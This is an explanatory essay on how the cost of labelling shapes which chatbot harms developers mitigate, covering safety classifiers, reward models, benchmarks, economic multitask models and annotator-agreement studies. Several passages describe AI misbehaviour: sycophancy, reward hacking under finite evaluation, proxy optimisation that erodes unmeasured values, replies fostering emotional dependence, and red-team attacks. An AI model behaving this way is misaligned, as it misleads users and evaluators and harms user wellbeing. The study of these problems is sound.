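# How the cost of labels shapes which AI harms are trained against

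## What a label is and what the claim about cheap labels says

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from large collections of human writing. Those collections contain abuse, falsehoods and dangerous instructions, and a model trained on them will reproduce such material unless its developer intervenes. Developers intervene mostly by training and testing the model on pieces of text they have gathered and labelled. A label is a judgement about a piece of text, such as "harmful" or "not harmful".

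Labels differ enormously in cost. A reader can recognise a slur or an explicit image in seconds, but nobody can tell from one good answer to a homework question whether a student who gets such answers every evening will know less algebra by June. Some researchers suspect that AI safety work therefore puts more effort into harms with cheap labels than into harms that spread thinly or arrive late. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a related idea they call "trajectory neglect". They argue that engineers can reproduce a recorded failure and hand it to a team, while a concern that takes months of observation has no obvious place in the same workflow. Their position paper does not measure how much effort goes into each kind of problem. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) makes the broader criticism that research on alignment, the attempt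 to fit models to human values, has so far dealt with risks that are visible at a single point in time.

### From a label to a safeguard

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a letter of complaint about a neighbour, and the chatbot's draft contains an ethnic slur. A developer can act against such a reply at five points, and needs labels at each of them.

The earliest is the training text, where the model picked up the slur. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a version of GPT-4 as a model judge, which is a language model that labels in place of a person. It scored web pages from 0 to 5 for risk and gave a short reason for each score. They then trained a classifier, a small program that learns to sort text the way the labels do, on 10,000 labelled examples and used it to filter 600 billion tokens, the word fragments from which models learn. A forum post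 containing the slur gets a high score, and the developer can then delete it, rewrite it or add a warning tag. Labels are so attractive to developers because a classifier trained on 10,000 of them can filter more text than any staff could read.

A similar classifier can screen the live system by scoring each request and each draft reply. The product withholds a draft that scores too high. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists classifiers of this kind among the ways a developer such as Google DeepMind can detect misuse.

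Developers also train on preferences. Raters see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their picks and scores new replies, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often. Raters who see a polite draft beside the draft with the slur will choose the polite one, and the slur becomes rarer even in letters that no rater saw.

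To teach refusals, developers write or generate dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request, such as asking for a slur, and the assistant declines. Maini and colleagues made theirs from the worst web text, with scores of 4 or 5, and instructed the generating model to explain each refusal and offer an alternative where possible. With these dialogues and their other changes to the training text, the share of attacks that drew harmful output from their small model fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a softer variant, "safe completions", which trains the model to give a partial or general answer where full detail could be unsafe.

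The last place is the release test. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that lets a developer compare two models on the same harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, and the score for harassment and threats rises from 0.653 to 0.706. OpenAI uses language models to check whether a reply breaks company policy. The items are deliberately hard, so the scores don't measure error rates in everyday use. Developers also do red teaming, in which people or other models deliberately try to make the system misbehave, and the prompts that succeed can become new test items or training examples.

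### A reply that passes every step

In another hypothetical exchange, a user writes late at night about a quarrel with her sister, the third this month. The chatbot replies kindly, calling the situation exhausting, telling her that her reaction makes sense and inviting her to come back whenever she wants to talk. Each such reply also makes her very slightly less likely to call her sister.

A filter on training text will not catch a sympathetic reply that encourages dependence, because a scorer would not mark web pages full of such sympathy as risky. Maini and colleagues generated refusals for categories that include harassment, malware, fraud and privacy violations, but not dependence. More recently, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered sexual and similar material and personal data out of its training text and left tailored detection of individual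 harms for later. A live classifier trained on labels like these also lets the reply through, and the user has asked for nothing that a model should refuse.

The reward model may even favour the reply, since raters could easily prefer it to a cooler answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models trained on human approval sometimes pander to the user, a behaviour known as sycophancy. If raters do prefer the reply, their labels reinforce the behaviour that training should reduce.

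The release test comes closest to detecting the reply. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Its guide to the problem lists signs such as exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. A user who writes that she would rather talk to an AI than to real people shows such a sign. On conversations of this sort, GPT-5's score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 between the two versions. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) also tests for traces in the text. In one of its cases, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash described itself as a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

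The reply about the sister contains nothing so overt. It passes because a reader has no grounds to mark it harmful at any step. OpenAI describes recognizing risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge, and its work on this so far covers self-harm and harm to others.

### What makes a label expensive

Label cost is everything a developer needs to spend to get one trustworthy label. This includes reading time, which ranges from a glance for a slur to minutes for a conversation of forty messages. Some labels also require experts, whose time costs more. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot's advice on whether to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, to a 75-year-old woman with kidney disease and a history of falls. Judging that answer takes medical training, and even an experienced doctor needs time for it. When people disagree, as they do over what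 a chatbot should tell a family that is arguing about euthanasia, a developer who wants a dependable label has to collect several opinions and settle the differences.

The remaining part is waiting. A developer with money can hire more readers or better ones, but that doesn't shorten a three-month wait. By the time the label arrives, the developer may have replaced the model it describes.

Waiting matters most for delayed harm, which appears long after the interaction that contributed to it. Diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people or interactions that no single output looks harmful. The two often occur together, as in the case of the sister, but not always. For example, bad advice about a drug may do its damage ten years later, but a doctor can recognize the advice as bad today. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) listed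 21 risks and warned that they had probably missed others that would become visible only with time.

A more basic distinction is between harm visible in the text, which a reader can identify from the output or the conversation, and harm visible only in outcomes, which someone can identify only by observing what later happens to people or institutions. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes toxic language, which is apparent from one response, from behaviour that looks benign in each response and becomes worrying only as a pattern across a conversation. A reader who sees the whole transcript can still find such a pattern, though this takes more work. But a reader who finds manipulative language in a transcript cannot tell from it whether the user gave in.

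Observing users raises another problem, which Li and colleagues call attribution. A person who grows more isolated while using a chatbot may have turned to it because she was already isolated. To tell whether the chatbot contributed, researchers need a comparison group, which gives them the average effect of a style of reply on a group of people. They cannot tell from that average which of several thousand replies to mark as harmful.

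Label costs can fall, however. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that once experiments with people have tied a pattern in the text to a human outcome, developers can label later text by checking for the pattern alone, without running another study.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim about cheap labels comes in three strengths.

The correlation version of the claim is only that harms with cheaper labels tend to receive more mitigation effort. Checking it requires ranking the same harms by label cost and by mitigation effort, then comparing the rankings. The two rankings must be made independently, because a researcher who already knows which harms received the most effort may be biased toward judging their labels cheap.

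The causal version of the claim is that developers put effort into some harms because the labels are cheap. Showing this requires a case in which label cost changed while the seriousness of the harm, the law and public pressure stayed roughly the same. One such case would be if a text test for dependence were validated and work on dependence then grew. Developers' stated reasons are also evidence, though weaker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that a danger must meet before the company tracks it most closely, and one is that it be measurable. But a measurable danger isn't necessarily cheap to measure, and the same document allows for laboratory studies in its tests of biological risk.

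The excess version adds that cheap-to-label harms receive more effort than they justify. This requires a measure of severity. One candidate is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. Assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and 11% for inequality and unemployment. By that measure, a diffuse harm rates almost as high as a vivid one. However, these figures are forecasts, and they don't show how much one developer could lower either risk by spending another million dollars, which the excess version depends on.

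The causal version can be true while the excess version is false, because a developer with a fixed budget may prevent more harm by spending it where labels are cheap. The reverse can also happen, if a developer overspends on some harm for reasons unrelated to labels.

There are at least five such reasons, and each is a rival explanation for any match between effort and cheapness:

- **Severity:** developers may work hardest against the worst outcomes, and OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
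- **Prevalence:** they may go where harmful cases are most common among the conversations they handle.
- **Legal duty:** they may do what the law demands, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework to show how its practices fit requirements in California and the European Union.
- **Reputation:** a slur fits in a screenshot and a slow loss of skill does not, so embarrassment may drive the work.
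- **Limited power:** developers may leave alone what they cannot fix, and Shah and colleagues set aside harms that arise from the interplay of many people and organisations partly because they are "much harder for an AI developer to address".

Several of these factors tend to occur together with cheap labels. The slur in the letter is quick to label, easy to photograph and possible for the developer to remove, so any of these three features could explain heavy effort against it equally well.

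### Ways to count effort

Mitigation effort can mean money spent, labels collected, tests run or safeguards deployed. Outsiders rarely see how much is spent, so they tend to count the datasets, benchmarks, papers and policies that developers and academics publish.

These counts can rank the same harm differently. Catastrophic harm is central to the leading developers' safety frameworks, but few of the 2,182 AI safety papers studied in *Whose Safety?* (2026) address it, so it would rank much lower in a count of papers than in a count of frameworks, where it would be near the top. Spending and test counts can also disagree, because expensive labels inflate a budget. Emotional reliance and harassment each take up one line in OpenAI's table of release tests, but the work on emotional reliance, psychosis and suicide drew on more than 170 clinicians, whose work included reviewing over 1,800 replies.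 A harm with expensive labels can therefore look favoured when judged by spending per label, even if it has few labels and few tests.

The method of counting can also skew the result. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveys how 55 technical reports on language models describe their filters for harmful training text. Its search terms included "toxic", "bias", "hate" and "stereotype", which are more likely to find a filter against hate speech than a filter against, say, text that encourages dependence, if any developer has built one.

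## Economic models of effort when only some outcomes are measured

A count of filters or tests shows where developers have put their effort, but not whether they should have put it elsewhere. Judging that requires a model of how someone with limited time or money should divide it among several goals. Economists have had such a model since 1991, although they built it for employees.

### Paying teachers for test scores

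A principal is someone who wants work done, and an agent is the person who does it. The principal usually can't observe effort, so they pay for some measurable result instead. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked what happens when a job has several parts and only some of them produce measurable results. One of their examples is the debate at the time over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and practice in speaking and writing, and to drill the basic skills covered by standardised tests.

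In the model, the agent decides how much effort to put into each task. This effort brings the principal a benefit B and costs the agent C. The principal sees a noisy signal of the effort and pays a fixed salary plus a bonus rate, α, for each unit of the signal. A higher rate leads to more effort, but it also makes the agent's income depend more on luck, and an agent who dislikes risk wants compensation. The best rates maximise the benefit minus the costs of effort and risk.

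When the tasks don't affect each other and their measurement errors are unrelated, the best rate for task 1 is

α₁ = B₁ / (1 + r·C₁₁·σ₁²)

If the test has no error, σ₁² is zero and the teacher receives the full value of any extra effort. The best bonus shrinks as the test gets noisier.

Now suppose that the two tasks compete for the teacher's time, and that the school can test basic skills (task 1) but has no measure at all of higher-order thinking (task 2). The best bonus for basic skills becomes

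α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The symbols mean the following:

- **B₁ and B₂** are what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the school.
- **C₁₁ and C₂₂** are how quickly further effort on a task becomes more costly to the teacher as the teacher does more of it.
- **C₁₂** is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. It is positive if the tasks compete and negative if doing one makes the other easier.
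- **r** is the teacher's dislike of risk.
- **σ₁²** is the variance of the error in the test.

Both formulas are special cases of α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′, which covers any number of tasks. Here α is the list of bonus rates, B′ is the list of marginal benefits, [Cᵢⱼ] is the table of C terms, Σ is the table of error variances and covariances, and I is the identity matrix.

The term B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ represents the loss that can occur when a strong reward for one task reduces effort on another. The school pays no bonus for thinking skills, so the teacher works on them only as much as the teacher finds satisfying. Each extra unit of effort on basic skills then reduces effort on thinking skills by C₁₂/C₂₂ units, and each of those lost units reduces the school's benefit by B₂. The school should subtract this loss from the bonus it would otherwise pay for basic skills.

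For example, suppose both tasks are worth 1 per unit, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1, C₁₂ is 0.5 and the test is perfect. Without a bonus, the teacher would put one unit of effort into each task. A bonus of 1, the full value of basic skills, raises effort on them to 2.33 units and cuts effort on thinking skills to 0.33. The school and the teacher together end up no better off than with no bonus. The formula gives a bonus of 0.5, which changes the efforts to 1.67 and 0.67 and produces a better joint result than either no bonus or a bonus of 1.

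If the tasks are perfect substitutes, meaning the teacher cares only about total hours worked, the best bonus falls to zero even though the test is perfect. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's care and courtesy. A fixed fee is best there, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part and that the contractor will do some work without a bonus. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmstrom, 2018) explains that a principal can encourage a hard-to-measure task either by paying for whatever poor measure exists or by paying less for the easily measured one.

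How much performance on the unmeasured task falls in practice depends on the setting. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2013), Hong, Hossain and colleagues offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity and had inspectors check quality without the workers' knowledge. Workers on a flat wage produced much more, and the quality of their work fell sharply. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced slightly more with no loss of quality.

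An AI company that promoted its safety staff for better benchmark scores would be in the school's position. If harassment had a benchmark and emotional dependence did not, staff who worked on both would have reason to spend more of their time on reducing harassment. As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong bonuses and the others to a second worker with weak ones. A company could do this by creating a separate team for dependence, if the two kinds of work can be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that tasks such as speed and quality often can't be separated.

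### The AI system as the agent

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same model to the AI system itself. The system is the agent, and the measure is the evaluation used in training, such as a reward model. The evaluation scores only some of a reply's many qualities, but the system has to divide a fixed amount of effort, meaning computation, among all of them.

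In one model, an AI system's behaviour follows a mixture of the evaluation score and the developer's real aims. The mixture depends on λ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the system follows the score more closely. If a quality has true importance w and the evaluation rewards it with weight r, the system gives it weight λr + (1 − λ)w. An unscored quality gets only (1 − λ)w. Dividing the system's weight by w gives the distortion index. If λ is 0.6 and the evaluation gives scored qualities their true weight, the index is 1 for a scored quality and 0.4 for an unscored one. Suppose two qualities are equally important, only one is scored, and each improves with the square root of effort. The system then puts 86% of its effort into the scored one, although an even split would be best.

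Wang and Huang prove that an unscored quality never gets more than its ideal share of effort, and gets less under mild further conditions. They apply the index to sycophancy, which they predict when raters struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing error. The proof doesn't establish the size of the effect, which depends on λ, and they leave experimental tests to future work.

### Goals that leave something out

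A teacher has some reason to teach thinking skills even without a bonus, and Wang and Huang's system keeps some of its developer's aims. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines the more extreme case of a machine that optimises only its stated goal. In the model, a person values L attributes of the world but can include only J of them in the goal, where J is smaller than L. This incomplete goal is called a proxy. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes.

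Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer includes only revenue and quality in the system's goal. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four attributes to sum to at most 100. An even spread gives 5 of each, or 20 in total. A system that maximises revenue plus quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, the total value rises at first and then falls quickly. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the designer picks.

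Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles, every attribute omitted from the goal ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the system could trade some of it for more of something in the goal, so the optimisation would not have settled. The theorem alone doesn't prove that the person ends up worse off, because the gains could outweigh the losses.

The second theorem is stronger. Under certain conditions, for any level of overall value, however low, optimising any incomplete goal eventually pushes the person down to that level or below it. The conditions are demanding:

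- The goal never changes and the system pursues it as far as it can.
- The person always prefers more of each attribute, and more of any attribute uses up shared resources.
- The states that are both possible and at least as good as any chosen level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough for its loss to outweigh the gains.

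The third condition arises mainly from diminishing returns. As an attribute grows, each additional unit benefits the person less relative to the resources it uses.

These conditions determine which AI harms the theorem covers. A classifier that blocks slurs doesn't become more accurate when students forget their algebra, so the theorem gives no reason to expect better slur filters to weaken students' algebra skills. Training a chatbot on users' approval fits the conditions more closely. A reply may win approval by encouraging another long conversation, which leaves the user less time that evening for other people. But the user can lose only the hours in that evening, so this harm is limited unless it leads to something worse.

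Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the system to leave the omitted attributes exactly as they were, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of those attributes. The second is for the person to keep updating the goal to include whatever matters most at the time. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. Delayed harm makes that difficult. If a developer learns in June about harm that a chatbot began causing its users in January, the system has been pursuing the wrong goal for five months.

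### A budget for two harms

The models so far describe how people and machines respond to rewards that someone has already set. But how should a developer divide money between two harms when labels for one cost much more than labels for the other?

Suppose that abusive language and emotional dependence each do 100 units of damage. Buying n labels for either harm reduces its damage to 100·exp(−n/10,000), so the first 10,000 labels remove 63 units and each further batch removes less. A label for abuse costs $0.50, while one for dependence costs $25 because several trained readers have to read a long conversation. The developer has $50,000.

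At first, a dollar spent on abuse labels prevents fifty times as much damage as a dollar spent on dependence labels. So the developer should buy only abuse labels until the damage from abuse has fallen to 2 units, which takes about 39,100 labels and $19,560. After that, the developer should buy equal numbers of both kinds, so about 98 cents of every further dollar goes to dependence labels. The table compares this plan with three others.

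| Plan | Abuse labels | Dependence labels | Damage left from abuse | Damage left from dependence | Total damage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 40,300 | 1,190 | 1.8 | 88.7 | 90.5 |
| Equal money | 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 90.5 | 91.2 |
| Equal labels | 1,960 | 1,960 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 164.4 |
| All money on abuse | 100,000 | 0 | almost 0 | 100 | 100 |

The best plan spends about $20,200 of the $50,000 on abuse and $29,800 on dependence. It buys 34 abuse labels for every dependence label, so an outsider who counted labels might call dependence neglected, although someone with access to the accounts would see that it gets more money. A user would notice that almost all the remaining damage comes from dependence. Yet no other division of the budget leaves less damage, and requiring equal numbers of labels would leave far more.

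If effort is measured by the number of labels, the causal version of the claim about cheap labels is true for this developer, because the difference in price causes the difference in the number of labels. The excess version is false. With a budget below $19,560, the developer would be right to buy no dependence labels. So buying fewer labels for one harm than for another, or none, doesn't prove that a developer has made a mistake.

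Distortion requires some further fault, such as treating an unmeasured harm as if it did not exist. Suppose the planner works from a chart that shows abuse but not dependence. The planner then spends all $50,000 on reducing abuse, and total damage rises from 90.5 to 100. The last $29,800 removes less than 2 units of abuse, when it could have removed 11 units of dependence.

Giving a harm too little weight is much less damaging in this example than giving it none. If the planner believed that dependence did only 10 units of damage, a tenth of the true figure, the developer would still buy about 740 dependence labels and finish with 93 units in total. The planner would spend nothing on dependence only if it put the damage below about a quarter of a unit. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) makes a related distinction. It distinguishes misweighting, where an AI agent's goal includes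 the right things but gets their relative importance wrong, from errors of scope, where the goal measures them over too narrow a domain. A developer who looks for harm only in single replies makes an error of scope, and can then measure dependence as zero however heavily they would weigh it.

The loss from ignoring a harm also grows as its labels become cheaper. If a dependence label cost $5 instead of $25, the best split would leave about 55 units of damage, while the planner with no budget line for dependence would still leave 100. The excess version of the claim is therefore most worth checking for harms that developers could measure at a moderate price but don't.

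### Testing the assumptions

The budget example assumes that labels for abuse have no effect on dependence, but training against abuse might also reduce dependence. If each abuse label reduced dependence by more than one-fiftieth as much as a dependence label does, the developer should buy only abuse labels, since they would be the cheaper way to reduce both harms. If the fraction were one-tenth, spending the whole budget on abuse labels would leave about 37 units of harm in total. Measuring these spillovers would take training experiments. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a scored quality can benefit an unscored one, but argue that some under-investment remains as long as the two are imperfectly correlated.

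The spillover can also be harmful. Training against abuse might make a chatbot gentler and so easier to depend on. If each abuse label undid one-fiftieth of what a dependence label achieves, spending the whole budget on abuse labels would leave 122 units of harm, because dependence would get worse instead of staying the same as in the original example. This resembles the teacher's case, where the measured task takes away from the unmeasured one.

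The assumption that both harms respond equally to labels also favors putting effort into dependence. A label on a slur shows the model exactly what to avoid, but a label on a forty-message conversation may not show which message caused the harm. If the model learned less from a dependence label than from an abuse label, even more of the effort should go to abuse.

The developer must also decide whether $50,000 is enough. At the best split, preventing one more unit of damage costs about $2,800. If a unit of damage costs users more than that, the developer should spend more in total, with most of the increase going to dependence. Doubling the budget would reduce damage from 90.5 to about 74. A company can therefore divide its safety budget perfectly and still leave a costly harm largely untreated because the budget is too small.

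The developer can also spend money on making labels cheaper, an option that a planner who takes label prices as given will miss. One way to do this is to use the validated text patterns that Ibrahim and colleagues propose. Suppose a $20,000 study cut the price of a dependence label to $5. Dividing the remaining $30,000 well would leave about 79 units, which is better than the 90.5 left by spending the full budget without the study.

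Finally, the example assumes that the developer knows how much damage each harm does. Uncertainty alone is no reason to spend less on a harm. If dependence were equally likely to do no damage or 200 units, its expected damage would still be 100, and the split with the lowest expected damage would be the same. But estimates of severity often come from the same labels and studies that the budget pays for. A developer who buys no labels for dependence gets little evidence that it is serious, and may take the lack of evidence as a reason to buy none next year.

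### When the measure stops working

The example has so far assumed that the labels measure abuse accurately, however hard the developer pushes the number down. Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt this. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control (reprinted in Goodhart 1984, *Problems of Monetary Management*). The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the example, more abuse may remain than the 1.8 units measured. A model trained on 40,300 labels may learn to avoid the insults its raters recognised and go on insulting people in politer words. The developer would then have overestimated its success on the harm it measured most, and some of the spending on abuse that looked excessive would still be needed.

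Campbell's law is also relevant here. It holds that people corrupt a measure when decisions depend on it, and that the measure in turn distorts the activity it monitors. The psychologist Donald Campbell applied the law to social programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), with school tests as one example. Holmstrom describes a later case in Atlanta, where investigators found cheating on a 2009 test in 44 of 56 schools and held 178 teachers and principals responsible for correcting students' answers. In the 1991 model, teachers neglect thinking skills but the scores still reflect what students know about the basics, whereas the Atlanta scores no longer reflected even that.

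Wang and Huang use the names Goodhart and Campbell for two stages in the behaviour of AI systems. In the Goodhart stage, the system moves effort toward whatever the evaluation covers, and a developer can help by covering more. In the Campbell stage, a more capable system produces work that is harder to evaluate, so the effective coverage shrinks and buying more labels may not restore it. They conjecture that there is a threshold between the stages and give a partial argument for it.

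## Annotation studies: the cost of labelling harm visible in a text

The budget example assumed that an abuse label costs $0.50 and a dependence label costs $25. Testing the claim about cheap labels requires actual costs, which have to come from studies of labelling itself rather than from how many labels developers buy.

### How often readers agree

Most labelling studies report how often people agree, which affects cost because a developer needs more readers when agreement is low. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) studied attacks by paid workers on chatbots from the AI company Anthropic. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts, 500 from each of two models, and rated from 0 to 4 how far the attacker had succeeded in making the assistant say something bad. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was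 0.32 on a scale called kappa. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's own rating raised it to 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues describe this agreement as poor to fair, even though the reviewers could read the whole conversation.

Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Suppose two readers agree on 85% of replies. If each marks half the replies as harmful, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.70. If each marks 90% as harmful, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.17. A low kappa can therefore mean either that the harm is hard to judge or that nearly all the labels are the same. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three raters looked for manipulative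 habits in 24 outputs from chatbots used for creative work. Kappa was 0.63 for tone policing and 0.11 for sycophancy, the latter largely because the raters saw sycophancy almost everywhere.

A simple model shows how disagreement raises the cost of a label by requiring more readers. Suppose half of all replies are harmful and each reader independently gives the right answer with probability p. Kappa between two readers is then (2p − 1)². At a kappa of 0.64, each reader is right 90% of the time, and a majority vote of three is right 97% of the time. Reaching the same accuracy takes 13 readers at a kappa of 0.25 and about 37 at 0.09.

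The model assumes that a right answer exists and that readers make mistakes independently. Adding readers won't correct a mistake they all make. If readers hold different norms, a vote only shows which norm is more common among them.

High agreement saves money in the same way. For *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, two annotators each labelled the same 500 prompts and reached kappas of 0.82 to 0.89. A single annotator was then enough for each of the other 10,254 prompts, so the work took 11,254 judgements instead of the 21,508 needed to label every prompt twice.

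### Which harms divide readers

Kim, Tanase and Mallon (*DisaBench*, 2026) asked four people with experience of disability to label 525 chatbot replies to prompts about disability, with two people reading each reply. Agreement between readers averaged a kappa of 0.31. They agreed most about stereotyping and physical danger, such as telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Kappa fell to 0.18 for erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters, and to 0.09 for pity and glorification, though each of these two figures is based on only about 30 replies.

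Agreement was low even though the readers considered the harm serious. When all four rated the prompts themselves from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, those on erasure averaged 4.55, among the highest scores. A fifth person then reviewed the 143 replies on which the two readers had disagreed and judged 57 of them harmful. The original pairs had agreed on only about 67 harmful replies. A developer who kept only undisputed labels, a cheap way to clean a dataset, would have thrown out nearly half of the harmful examples.

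Some disagreement between raters comes from vague questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, while building Sparrow, a chatbot from the AI company DeepMind. Raters judged 1,078 dialogues against specific rules, such as a ban on threats, and against a general rule not to be harmful. Agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. In *HarmPot* (2024), raters estimated how much offline harm a social media post could cause. Their agreement was 0.25 in a first round of about 500 posts and 0.53 after the researchers revised the categories and guidelines. A developer pays for better guidelines once and can spread that cost over every later label.

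Raters agreed much less in *Farsight* (2024), where they judged 895 descriptions of harms that AI applications might cause. Average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Raters were given only a statement to agree or disagree with on a four-point scale, so clearer guidelines might have helped here too. But a description of a possible harm contains little evidence about how often the harm will happen.

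How much annotators need to agree depends on what the labels are for. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports a second round of annotation on 400 items from a dataset that Anthropic released for training chatbots. Agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.50. One annotator called a lukewarm reply about the Black Lives Matter movement harmful, while another found it acceptable. Yet the two rounds counted almost the same number of harmful items, 162 and 170, because the disagreements nearly cancelled out. Labels this noisy can be good enough for estimating how often a model misbehaves, but they are worse for teaching a model which replies to avoid, because a wrong label rewards the wrong reply. A developer may therefore have to spend more on labels to train against a harm than to test for it.

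### What Sparrow's raters could not label

Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that their methods addressed only "instance harms detectable by raters without significant help". An instance harm, such as a slur, is contained in a single reply. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with distributional harm, which appears only across many replies. For example, a chatbot that refers to nearly every doctor as "he" is biased, even if nothing is wrong with any one of those replies.

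Distributional harm is spread across many replies, but it can be inexpensive to measure. For example, a program can count the pronouns in 10,000 replies in seconds. However, the count describes the model as a whole. No single reply deserves the label "harmful", so a rater comparing two replies has no reason to object to either.

Training on raters' judgements made Sparrow follow its rules better, and when people tried to make it break them, it did so in only 8% of conversations. But it also became more biased in answering ambiguous questions about social groups. Glaese and colleagues scored its answers from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always in line with it), and the average rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after training. Much of the increase seems to come from the trained model answering less often that it didn't know.

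The words "without significant help" exclude other harms. In one test conversation, a user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend, and Sparrow remarked that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it hadn't, and a third noticed that Sparrow hadn't made clear that it has no gender. Glaese and colleagues suspect that subtle cases need this kind of discussion. If so, a developer has to pay for several people's time on one label. The researchers also left privacy and social, linguistic and environmental justice partly or wholly to other methods.

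Glaese and colleagues chose their rules with their method in mind, focusing on harms that they could express in a short rule and reduce through human feedback. This is direct evidence that ease of labelling can determine which harms a project works on. It is limited evidence about developers' priorities, because they meant the rules to test a technique and say that the set is incomplete.

### Labels that need outside knowledge

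Some harms appear in a single reply, but reading the reply isn't enough to identify them. Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, screens requests and replies for 14 kinds of harm. Its model card, in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, warns that three of them (defamation, intellectual property and elections) may require "factual, up-to-date knowledge". Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* defines defamation as content about a real, living person that is verifiably false and likely to injure their reputation.

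If a chatbot writes that a named councillor took a bribe, the labeller has to look up whether the claim is fact or libel, because the sentence reads the same either way. Labels on election information can also expire, because the right polling hours for one election may be wrong for the next. The Llama Guard 4 classifier's knowledge ends in August 2024, according to PromptLayer's *Llama Guard 4 12B*.

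Labellers have to do research to produce these labels, but they don't have to wait for an outcome. A developer can reduce the work by giving them the relevant sources. Glaese and colleagues showed search results beside Sparrow's replies so that raters could check claims without doing their own research.

Other labels require a specialist. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their workers could evaluate answers to requests for instructions on building a bomb or making methamphetamine. Anyone can see that a chatbot has complied with such a request, but judging whether the instructions would work takes knowledge of weapons or chemistry. Labelling how dangerous a reply is can therefore cost more than labelling whether it complies.

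### Cheap labels that are wrong

Readers can also agree on a wrong label. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that several widely used datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity. Classifiers trained on these labels learned the same bias. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was in, they were less likely to call it offensive. The quick labels were wrong because annotators lacked this context, which would have cost little to add.

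Perspective, run by the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, has provided free toxicity labels since 2017. Users submit a short text and receive a score between 0 and 1 in about a tenth of a second. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to filter training text in 29 of these papers and to evaluate language models in 61.

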